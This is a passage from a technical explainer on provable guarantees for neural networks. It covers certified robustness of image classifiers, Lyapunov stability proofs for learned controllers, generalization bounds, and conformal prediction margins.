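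More noise raises the largest possible radius but hides detail in the image. On ImageNet, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.0 cut ordinary accuracy from 74.4 to 56.0 percent. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ for each image. The guarantee holds within the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their probabilities of failure are added together. At a radius of 2, this system certified 17 percent of ImageNet images, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified none. At a radius of 1, the fixed $\sigma$ certified more images, 52.4 percent against 48.0.

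The guarantee is also weak when an opponent can change every pixel. If each of an image's $d$ values changes by $t$, the total change has length $t\sqrt d$, so a radius of $R$ covers $t \le R/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, a radius of 1.16 covers about five brightness steps per value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers three quarters of a step. Covering eight steps at that size would require a radius of about 12. With $p = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the noise would then have to be about 5, which is five times the full range from black to white.

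Higher resolution is harmless if the extra pixels repeat their neighbours. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so $\sigma$ can double, which makes up for the larger $\sqrt d$. Higher resolution does reduce the provable robustness when the classifier needs the fine detail that averaging would remove.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The figures below are among the strongest in each group's own comparisons. No single competition covers all three methods, so other groups may have done better.

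| Images | Method | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certified training (MTL-IBP) | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified training (intervals) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
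| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\ell_2$, 1 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded | $\ell_2$, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\ell_2$, 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

The certified-training results come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the Lipschitz results from Hu and colleagues. The smoothing results come from Sun and colleagues, who tested an earlier method by Carlini and colleagues in which a generative model removes the noise before the image is classified. The smoothing guarantees hold with 99.9 percent confidence for each image, while the others are meant to be certain. Kaulen and colleagues did not test on full ImageNet, but on a smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, their highest certified accuracy was 30.7 percent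 for changes of up to 1/255, with ordinary accuracy of 39.8 percent.

Rows with different norms are hard to compare, but two of them are roughly comparable. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.42 covers changes of up to 1.9/255 in every value at once, plus larger changes to a few values. On these similar tasks, the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified accuracy of 55.8 percent, against 64.5 percent for certified training, but its ordinary accuracy was almost 13 points higher. It also benefited from artificial training images.

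On ImageNet, smoothing certified more than twice as many images at a radius of 1 as the Lipschitz-bounded network, but it needs 10,000 runs per image, compared with one for the network. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, neither result covers changing every value by one brightness step. The smaller radius of 0.14 covers a one-step change in at most 1,296 of the 150,528 values.

Networks without guarantees do much better against known attacks. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that resisted attacks with changes of up to 8/255 on 74 percent of CIFAR-10 images, about twice the best certified figure in the table. Some of that gap may be real robustness that nobody can yet prove, and some may be failures that the attacks missed. Training the network took 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers expect the method to level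 off at 90 percent, and they estimated that getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that look minor to a person are large when measured pixel by pixel. Suppose a white line, one pixel wide and 224 pixels tall, crosses a black image. Moving it one pixel sideways changes 1,344 colour values by 1 each, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 37. Turning the camera by a few degrees moves far more than one line. A shadow that darkens a quarter of the image by 0.2 produces a distance of about 39. The largest radius in the table is 1, so none of these guarantees covers rotations, fog, snow or the low winter sun that troubles the drone.

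An engineer can describe a rotation by its angle and ask for a proof that covers a range of angles. Weather is harder because the proof depends on a simulator that generates realistic fog or snow, much as the aircraft-taxiing proofs depend on an image generator. In both cases, engineers first lack a specification of the changes that matter.

The ball can also contain changes that should alter the answer. Adding a one-pixel grey decimal point to a white label changes three colour values by 0.5 each, a distance of 0.87. If a program that reads medicine labels has a certified radius of 1 on a label marked "15 mg", it is certain to give the same reading when that pixel changes the label to "1.5 mg".

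The same problem arises with text. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-workers that certifies text classifiers against a given number of edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a character. Replacing one letter turns "the runway is now clear" into "the runway is not clear".

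## Proving that a learned controller keeps a system stable

A certified radius covers one answer about one image. A controller's output moves the machine, which changes the next input, so a small error can fade or grow over thousands of steps. Closed-loop stability therefore needs a different kind of proof. Engineers faced this problem in the 1960s with aircraft that adjusted their own controls in flight.

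### Controllers that tuned themselves

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an American rocket plane, broke up while returning from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains, the numbers by which a feedback controller multiplies each measured error. The right gain for an aircraft depends on speed and altitude, because control surfaces have more effect in thicker air. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered them a little. This worked well enough on 64 earlier flights. On the 65th, after an electrical fault and a spin, the plane dived into thickening air with its pitch gain still too high. It began to pitch violently, the system did not lower the gain, and the aircraft broke up.

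Investigators also found that Adams had misread an instrument and may have become disoriented, so the controller was one of several causes. But no stability proof covered the rule the MH-96 used to tune itself.

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several self-tuning controllers were stable. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT then showed how easily those controllers could fail. In a simplified version of their best-known example, engineers model a machine as $\dot y = -y + 2u$, where $y$ is the error to remove, $u$ is the control signal and the dot means rate of change. They set $u = -ky$ and let the gain $k$ grow at the rate $\dot k = \gamma y^2$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If the model is exact, then $\dot y = -(1+2k)y$, and the system is stable for every positive gain.

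The real machine, however, has an actuator that takes a fraction of a second to respond. With the actuator from Rohrs's example included, the loop at a fixed gain is stable only while

$$229 + 458k < 31 \times 259, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < 17.03$$

A small, persistent disturbance such as vibration keeps $y^2$ above zero on average, so the gain keeps rising and eventually passes 17. The original proof was correct but applied only to a machine without unmodelled dynamics (behaviour that the engineers' equations leave out).

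### What a stability proof has to show

Let $x$ be the state of the whole loop, measured so that the target is $x = 0$, and let $\dot x = f(x)$ describe how the machine and its controller move together. A function $V$ is a Lyapunov function on a region $B$ around the target if

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad \dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0$$

where the two inequalities hold for every $x$ in $B$ other than the target. The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the slope of $V$ in each direction, so $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. Nobody has to solve the equations of motion. The conditions concern one state at a time, yet together they cover every path that stays in $B$.

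A path that starts in $B$ might leave it before reaching the target, and the conditions guarantee nothing outside $B$. Engineers therefore look for a threshold $\rho$ such that the set where $V(x) < \rho$ lies inside $B$. Since $V can only fall along a path, a path that starts in this set must stay in it and approach the target. The set is then a proved region of attraction, though the true region may be larger.

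### Why a low test error is not enough

Consider a system with a single state variable, $\dot x = x + u$, which drifts away from zero if left alone. The command $u = -2x$ would stabilise it. Suppose a trained network only approximates that command, so that $u = -2x + e$, where the error $e$ may depend on $x$. Then $\dot x = -x + e$, and with $V = x^2$,

$$\dot V = 2x(-x+e) \;\le\; -2|x|\,\big(|x|-|e|\big)$$

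If the error is never more than half of $|x|$, then $\dot V \le -x^2 = -V$. $V$ therefore shrinks by at least 63 percent in every unit of time, so the state converges to zero.

If we know only that the error never exceeds 0.1, $V$ is guaranteed to decrease only while $|x|$ is above 0.1. The state converges to within 0.1 of the target but may get no closer, since a constant error of 0.1 would hold it at $x = 0.1$.

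Both arguments need a bound that holds at every state, whereas a test on sampled states measures an average. Suppose the network's error is zero except between $x = 0.50$ and $x = 0.52$, where it rises to 0.6 and falls back to zero. On test states spread evenly from −1 to 1, 99 percent of the network's answers are exactly right and the average error is 0.003. But the system stops moving wherever $e = x$, so every run that starts above 0.52 comes down to about 0.511 and stays there. The loop carries the system to the rare states where the network is wrong. A low average error therefore can't establish stability, however many states engineers test.

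A Lipschitz constant is more useful. If the error is zero at the target and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2, it never exceeds half of $|x|$, and this bound gives convergence to zero.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, generalise this reasoning to systems with several state variables. They assume a known limit on the disturbance at each state and require $V$ to fall, under the worst disturbance allowed, everywhere outside a small ball around the target. They then prove that the system ends up near the target and stays there, though it may never reach it exactly. For a simulated pendulum balancing upright, they included friction and an unsteady torque of up to 0.1 newton metres, and used a ball of radius 0.3 (combining the angle in radians with the speed in radians per second). The system provably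 stays inside a region covering 72 to 75 percent of the states they considered, compared with 23 percent for a standard linear controller and 29 percent for an earlier neural method.

### Training against a verifier

No general recipe produces a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system. Classical methods often search among polynomials, but some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. One of them is

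$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2$$

Many researchers now train a neural network to serve as $V$, often together with a second network that serves as the controller. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, used a typical loop of training and checking for a fixed controller:

1. Sample states from the region and train $V$ to lower a loss that penalises every sampled state where $V$ is not positive or does not fall.
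2. Give the trained function to a verifier, which searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. Add any violations to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that none remain.

On the two-variable system above, an early candidate with eight hidden units divided the region into 16 flat pieces, and the verifier found violations in ten of them. Further training eventually produced a valid function. The training needs no guarantee, because only the final check counts as proof. But the loop may run indefinitely without finding a valid function, and this doesn't show that the controller is unstable.

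Random starting weights often make things worse. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training a controller and $V$ together from scratch often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, then fit $V$ to that controller, and only then train both. They also build some candidates so that $V$ is positive for any choice of weights, for example as

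$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\|G(x)-G(0)\|^2$$

where $G$ is a network that never maps two different states to the same point. The verifier then only has to check that $V$ falls.

### Searching, splitting and counting pieces

Many researchers check the conditions with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. They use it to search for a state where $V$ does not fall. If the solver proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the region. dReal, a popular solver, can handle sines and the smooth functions inside many networks, but it slows down quickly as problems grow. In tests by Wei and colleagues, dReal needed about 16 minutes for a two-layer $V$ on the pendulum, and two of its four attempts ran past an hour. Their own method, which also uses bounds on how sharply $V$ can curve, took less than a second. On an eight-variable robot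 arm, it took about nine and a half hours on a GPU, while dReal had not finished after 12 hours.

A function that has no remaining violations can still be slow to verify, because training on individual bad states does not make the verifier's bounds any tighter. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, address this with a method called CT-BaB, which trains on boxes of states instead of single points. Controllers on computers act in steps, so the condition compares $V$ at one step with $V$ at the next. For every state $x_t$ in $B$ with $V(x_t) < \rho$, it requires

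$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1} \in B$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. As in certified training of classifiers, the loss uses a proved upper bound, here on the worst violation in each box. After every pass through the data, the program halves the boxes it cannot yet prove, choosing the direction that lowers the loss most. This is branch and bound during training. An extra term in the loss rewards a large region of attraction, since training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

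The hardest state-feedback test used a simulated drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training. The final check took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier controller, and the proved region was 16 times as large.

In a harder version, the controller has to estimate the state from measurements alone, so the system has eight variables, including the estimation errors. The check took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, but only because the verifier started from the boxes created in training. Without them, it had not finished after 12 hours. The proved region had 164 times the volume of the earlier one, which in eight dimensions corresponds to less than twice the width in each direction. It filled only about 0.1 percent of the box of states under study.

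Hyperlyve, the method of Yarbrough and colleagues, checks a ReLU network one flat piece at a time. On each piece, $V(x) = g\cdot x + c$ is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. The gradient $g$ is constant on the piece, so the remaining check is whether $g\cdot f(x) < 0$ there. Hyperlyve finds the pieces by starting from one and crossing each of its faces into the next, in parallel on many processors.

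Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete, so, as with other properties of ReLU networks, no verifier is likely to be fast on every candidate.

The largest system in their tests by number of variables was an epidemic model with ten connected groups of people. The model describes infections that die out naturally and has no learned controller. The whole loop of training and checking took 77 seconds, and the final $V$ had only 107 pieces. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out at an hour when checking finished functions for seven or more groups.

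A simulated two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller was much harder. The loop took 3,194 seconds, and the final $V$ had 3,010 pieces. Two other complete systems for finding Lyapunov functions timed out after an hour on the arm, and a third either produced no proof or proved stability only in a tiny region. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to check one finished function, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck again timed out.

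However, Vibecheck was faster at checking a function for a three-variable weather model, and a tool called FOSSIL was faster on the smallest epidemic models. Each group ran its own comparisons with its own networks and settings, so the figures below give only a sense of scale and can't be used to rank the tools.

| Simulated system | State variables | Method | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
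| Pendulum | 2 | CT-BaB | 2 seconds | Final check |
| Two-joint arm | 4 | Hyperlyve | 53 minutes | Training $V$ and checking it |
| Planar drone | 6 | CT-BaB | 49 seconds | Final check |
| Planar drone | 6 | Wei and colleagues | 8 minutes | Check that $V$ falls |
| Planar drone with estimated state | 8 | CT-BaB | 48 minutes | Final check |
| Factory robot arm | 8 | Wei and colleagues | 9.5 hours | Check that $V$ falls |
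| Epidemic, no controller | 10 | Hyperlyve | 77 seconds | Training $V$ and checking it |

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for 12. A drone moving in three dimensions needs 12 variables to describe its position, orientation and motion. CT-BaB places its boxes where they are needed, but the verifier still checked 2.7 billion of them for the drone with eight variables.

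### What the proofs leave out

Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box they check as certified, and they call it typically much larger than the regions competing methods prove. This comparison overstates Hyperlyve's advantage. In the system without a polynomial Lyapunov function, they checked the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. A path that starts at the corner $(10, 10)$ leaves the square at once, and $x_1$ climbs to about 8,100 before the path turns back. The path eventually converges, but a check confined to the square cannot prove that. The check proves convergence only for starting points in a set $V(x) < \rho$ that fits inside the square. The epidemic model avoids this problem because the infected share of a group always stays between 0 and 1.

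Verification is also difficult close to the target, where $V$ and its rate of change both approach zero and rounding errors can obscure their signs. Most tools therefore leave a small region around the target, or hole, unchecked. Hyperlyve's hole extends $10^{-6}$ from the target in each variable, while those of the other tools extend from about $10^{-4}$ to $0.1$, though one of these is measured on a different scale. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof with a hole does not establish asymptotic stability, meaning convergence to the target itself. A hole of $10^{-6}$ hardly matters in practice, because drones do not need to hover to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

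Engineers can use a second proof to cover the area near the target that the SMT solver leaves out. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the motion there as linear and bounds the error of that approximation. For one three-variable system, this argument works up to a radius of about 0.83, in units where the region extends 1 in each direction. The SMT solver covers everything in the region beyond a radius of 0.1, so the two proofs overlap.

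A more serious gap is that Hyperlyve, CT-BaB and the method of Ledesma Martin and Pauli all assume that the engineers know $f$ exactly. Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances, but only within a limit that the engineers must supply. Rohrs's actuator would invalidate the proofs that assume an exact $f$, and would also invalidate Wei and colleagues' proof if the actuator's effect exceeded the limit.

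### When engineers learn the dynamics from data

If nobody knows $f$, engineers can estimate it from measurements and look for one Lyapunov function that works for every machine consistent with the data. Suppose $\dot x = ax + u$, and the measurements show only that $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With $u = -2x$ and $V = x^2$,

$$\dot V = 2(a-2)\,x^2 \;\le\; -1.6\,x^2$$

for every possible $a$, so the proof holds without anyone knowing the exact value. If the measurements were so poor that $a$ might be 2.1, no proof for this controller could exist, because with that value the system diverges.

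Hu and colleagues apply this idea to systems of the form

$$\dot x = A\,Z(x,u)$$

where $Z$ is a known list of functions, such as $x_1$, $u$ and $x_1x_3$, and $A$ is an unknown matrix of numbers. Each measurement of the state, the command and the rate of change gives equations for $A$. Without noise, enough varied measurements determine $A$ exactly. In one simulation, 300 noiseless measurements of a chaotic system with three variables were enough to train a controller and prove it stable.

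When the data are noisy, many matrices fit them. If the engineers know a limit on the noise, they can add a safety margin to the condition that $V$ must fall, and the proof then covers every matrix that fits. The margin grows with the noise limit, so noisier data make a proof harder to find.

The guarantee still depends on the list $Z$. Extra functions do no harm, because their fitted coefficients can be zero. But if the list omits an actuator's delay, the proof doesn't cover the true machine, and more measurements of the same variables may only make the engineers more confident in a wrong model. Choosing $Z$ therefore requires engineering knowledge that the data alone can't supply.

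Another approach builds stability into the model. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which a network converts measurements into new coordinates $z$ that evolve as $z_{k+1} = Kz_k$. If training keeps the magnitude of every eigenvalue of $K$ below 1, these coordinates decay to zero. This guarantee covers only the model's predictions, so if the real machine is unstable, the model's long-run predictions will be wrong.

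Drgoňa and colleagues also describe networks that represent a machine by its stored energy and can't create energy from nothing. That constraint rules out many physically impossible predictions, but it doesn't ensure the model settles at the desired state, because its energy may be lowest somewhere else.

### When the controller keeps learning

A Lyapunov proof covers one controller. If the controller keeps learning during use, each update changes $f$, and the old proof no longer applies. Checking again after each update is rarely practical. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to check one function for the robot arm, and a controller that updates 100 times a second would change about 14,300 times in that period.

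Even a separate stability proof for each version of the controller would not guarantee that the system stays stable as the versions change. Each version may have its own Lyapunov function, and a state with low energy under one function can have high energy under the next. Switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments can therefore make the system diverge.

One solution is to keep a single $V$ across all updates and show that it falls for a range of commands. In the earlier example with one variable, $V = x^2$ falls whenever the command differs from $-2x$ by at most half of $|x|$. This result covers in advance any update that keeps the command between $-1.5x$ and $-2.5x$, however often updates happen. A simple safety filter could enforce these limits by clipping the command. The drawback is that the controller can never learn a command outside the limits, even a better one.

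Adaptive control theory offers a second solution, which is to treat the changing gain as part of the state. For the self-tuning controller with $\dot y = -(1+2k)y$ and $\dot k = \gamma y^2$, pick any fixed gain $k^* \ge 0$ and define

$$V(y,k) = \tfrac12\,y^2 + \tfrac1\gamma\,(k-k^*)^2$$

Then

$$\dot V = -(1+2k)\,y^2 + 2(k-k^*)\,y^2 = -(1+2k^*)\,y^2 \;\le\; 0$$

so one proof covers all future updates. It shows that $y$ goes to zero and that the gain stays bounded, although the gain need not approach $k^*$.

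Rohrs's objection applies to this calculation because it has no terms for the actuator's delay or for outside disturbances, and adding them can make $\dot V$ positive. Control engineers responded by capping the gain, or by pausing the learning whenever the error is small enough to be caused by disturbance alone. Both remedies require the engineer to quantify something the model leaves out. To cap the gain at 10, for example, the engineer has to know that the true limit is above 10.

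The algebra works because the command depends linearly on the quantity being learned. It does not carry over directly to a deep network whose weights all change, because the effect of each weight on the command depends on the others. A common compromise is to train most of the network beforehand and adjust only the last layer's weights during use.

### How far the guarantees have reached hardware

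The proofs by Yarbrough, Shi, Wei, Hu and Ledesma Martin and their colleagues concern simulated machines. Shi and colleagues say that the small number of state variables limits both their own work and earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions. The controllers also receive a short list of numbers, whereas in a drone that navigates by camera, the image network's errors affect the controller's input.

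Learned controllers with weaker stability theorems have flown real aircraft. In 2022, researchers at the California Institute of Technology flew a drone in a wind tunnel with a controller called Neural-Fly, in winds of up to about 12 metres a second. They had trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data to describe how wind pushes on the drone, and an adaptive rule adjusted the weights of the network's last layer during flight.

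Their theorem resembles the case with an error of at most 0.1. The drone's deviation from its planned path shrinks until it is below a limit that depends on how much of the wind's force the network fails to describe. The researchers could measure this error in the winds they tested, but they had no proof of its size in other winds.

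## What data can guarantee about error and uncertainty

A guarantee about new cases, such as winds not tested for Neural-Fly, needs an assumption that links those cases to the ones already seen. The usual assumption is that all the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. An engineer can then try to bound a network's average error using only its training data, or use fresh data to put a margin of error around each answer.

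### Stable training procedures

The measure of algorithmic stability is $\beta$, the most that replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss on any example. Let $R_{\text{emp}}$ be the model's average loss on its $n$ training examples and $R$ its average loss on new ones. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that if every loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

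$$R \;\le\; R_{\text{emp}} + \beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Their published version has $2\beta$ and $4n\beta$ because they define $\beta$ by removing an example, and replacing one can change the losses twice as much.

The proof has three steps. A training example and a new example come from the same source, so on average they differ only in that the model trained on one of them. Stability limits the effect of that difference to $\beta$, so the average gap between $R$ and $R_{\text{emp}}$ is at most $\beta$. Next, replacing one training example changes $R$ by at most $\beta$ and $R_{\text{emp}}$ by at most $\beta + M/n$, so it changes the gap by at most $2\beta + M/n$. The last term then follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which implies that a quantity depending only slightly on each of many independent examples is rarely far from its average.

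Support vector regression, a method older than deep learning, shows when the bound is useful. It picks the function that minimises the average error plus a penalty, $\lambda\|f\|^2$, on large or uneven functions. For suitably scaled inputs, Bousquet and Elisseeff's results give $\beta \le 1/(\lambda n)$. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and 95 percent confidence, the largest possible gap between $R$ and $R_{\text{emp}}$ is:

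| Penalty $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Gap, 2002 bound | Gap, 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.29 |

A gap of 2.5 is useless because no loss exceeds 1. As Feldman and Vondrak (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out, the 2002 bound is vacuous once $\beta$ reaches about $1/\sqrt n$. They proved a much better one, which Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved slightly to

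$$|R - R_{\text{emp}}| \;\lesssim\; \beta\,\log n\,\log(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The last column of the table sets the unspecified constants in this formula to 1, so its values are only illustrative. The formula can't be improved much, because *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the gap can be as large as the formula allows, apart from logarithmic factors.

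A heavy penalty also pulls the function towards zero, so the function may fit the data badly. The guarantee is then precise but applies to a poor model.

### What stability can establish for deep networks

Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that gradient descent on one example at a time is stable when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. As *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) gives the result,

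$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_k \alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the size of step $k$ and $G$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the parameters. With $G = 1$ and steps of 0.001, one pass through 10,000 examples gives $\beta \le 0.002$, and 100 passes give only $\beta \le 0.2$.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this kind of stability may be too strong a condition for large models with nonconvex losses, such as deep networks. The condition must hold for every data set and every example. Suppose a network fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Removing one mislabelled photograph from the training set can reverse the network's answer on that photograph. If the loss counts errors, $\beta$ is then 1, even though the network may behave the same everywhere else. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already observed that a procedure must accept some training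 errors to be stable in their sense.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show how much retraining and data it takes to test for a weaker, average kind of stability when the tester can run a training procedure but can't analyse its code. Suppose a test must establish that leaving out one example noticeably changes the prediction on at most 5 percent of new inputs, and may wrongly approve an unstable procedure at most 5 percent of the time. With ten full training runs, their theorem implies that the test would approve even a perfectly stable procedure at most 8 percent of the time. Reliable approval would take at least 59 runs and, if the labels are continuous, like the drone's position, about 59 times as much labelled data as one training run uses.

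### Bounds from compression and held-out data

Other bounds limit the complexity of the trained network. Suppose an engineer can describe the network in $C$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. The network is then one of at most about $2^C$ candidates, and adding up the chance that each one looks misleadingly good gives

$$R \;\le\; R_{\text{emp}} + M\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

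For 10,000 examples and $M = 1$, a 1,000-bit description adds 0.19, while a million-bit description adds 5.9, which is too much to be useful.

Language models have far more parameters than this, but they also have far more data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bounds for pretrained language models that were better than random guessing, treating each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead and extended the bounds to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on about two trillion tokens. At two bits per parameter, that model's description takes 140 billion bits, and the formula above would add only about 0.16. This is a rough illustration, because neighbouring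 tokens aren't independent and the actual proof has to allow for that.

*Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve as models grow, with a certified gap of 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. A nat is a logarithmic unit of loss, and 0.26 nats corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in the probability the model gives to the correct next token. These results concern text prediction, and a model that predicts text well can still state falsehoods, especially if its training text contains them.

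The first useful bounds for image classifiers date from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy guaranteed an error of at most about 17 percent on handwritten digits for a network whose test error was 2.5 percent. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, guaranteed at most 17.4 percent on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, lowered the bound to 12.4 percent, for a network with a test error of 4.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they guaranteed 44.6 percent against a test error of 19.4 percent, and they know of no earlier useful bound for that task.

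Göring and colleagues train one network on all the data and others on four fifths of it. They then add three rates for CIFAR-10:

1. A simple classifier gives each held-out image the majority label of the training images that lie closest to it in the smaller network's last hidden layer. It was wrong on 5.7 percent of them.
2. The simple classifier and the smaller network disagreed on 1.8 percent.
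3. The smaller network and the full network disagreed on 1.2 percent. This is a direct check of stability, but for these particular networks rather than for the training procedure, which is why Luo and Barber's result doesn't rule it out.

If the full network is wrong about an image, at least one of these three things must have happened. Allowing for sampling error raises the total from 8.7 to 12.4 percent.

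The third rate needs extra images, for which the researchers used the 10,000 standard test images without their labels. For certification, an ordinary test on fresh data works better than even the most sophisticated bound, because anyone who has the labels can count the full network's errors directly. An error of 4.3 percent on 10,000 independent images guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate is below 5 percent.

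Researchers also value the bounds because a test measures a network's error without explaining it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), on language models that grade other models' answers, says held-out tests are limited because they give two models with equal test error the same guarantee, even if one takes a thousand times as many bits to describe. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know the error rate.

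*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a class of networks can fit any labelling of some set of examples at least twice as large as the training set. Then no formula that uses only the training data and the trained network can estimate the true error to within about an eighth for every training procedure and every source of data. Useful bounds therefore have to assume something about the procedure or the source. The theorem doesn't apply to held-out tests because they use additional data.

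### A margin of error from 99 images

An average error rate does not show how reliable the drone's estimate from the current frame is. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and co-workers developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to the predictions of any trained model.

Suppose engineers collect 99 images that they did not use in training, with the drone's true position for each. For every image, they calculate the distance between the network's estimate and the true position, then sort the distances. If the 90th smallest is 14 centimetres, the program draws a circle with a radius of 14 centimetres around each new estimate in flight. The circle contains the true position with probability at least 90 percent.

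The proof needs only exchangeable data, meaning that the joint distribution of the 99 calibration images and the new one does not depend on their order. Call the 100 errors $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$, with $s_{100}$ belonging to the new image, and suppose no two are equal. Since any order is as likely as any other, $s_{100}$ is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The circle contains the truth exactly when $s_{100}$ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 errors, and this happens exactly when $s_{100}$ ranks among the 90 smallest of all 100. Therefore

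$$\Pr\big[\,y \in C(x)\,\big] \;=\; \frac{90}{100}$$

Ties can only raise the probability. In general, for $n$ calibration points and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the program uses the $k$th smallest error, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The method also works for classifiers, where the error score can be 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct class. The program then returns every class whose score is below the threshold.

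The proof does not depend on the network, so a bad network gets the same coverage with larger circles. The amount of data limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. With 99 points, the program can guarantee 99 percent coverage by using the largest error, but with 98 it would have to return the whole plane. Guaranteeing a miss rate of $10^{-9}$ would take nearly a billion points.

The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. Some sets of 99 images happen to be easy and produce a circle that is too small. Across sets of this size, the circle's true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 images per set, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

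### Why coverage can't hold for every image

Suppose 5 percent of the images have a shadow across the landing pad, and the circle contains the truth on 94 percent of the other images but only 14 percent of the shadowed ones. The average is $0.95 \times 94 + 0.05 \times 14 = 90$ percent, so the guarantee holds. An engineer would prefer 90 percent coverage for each image. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can deliver this for every distribution without returning useless sets.

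The reason is that a finite sample leaves out most possible inputs. Around any image $x$, we can choose a group of nearly identical images so rare that one appears only once in a billion frames. A sample of 10,000 images will almost certainly contain none of them. We can then choose any point on the airfield and imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that the drone is at that point whenever one of these rare images occurs. The program gets the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same set for $x$. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, that set must contain the chosen point with a probability of about 90 percent. Because this holds for every point on the airfield, the set must cover about 90 percent of the airfield on average.

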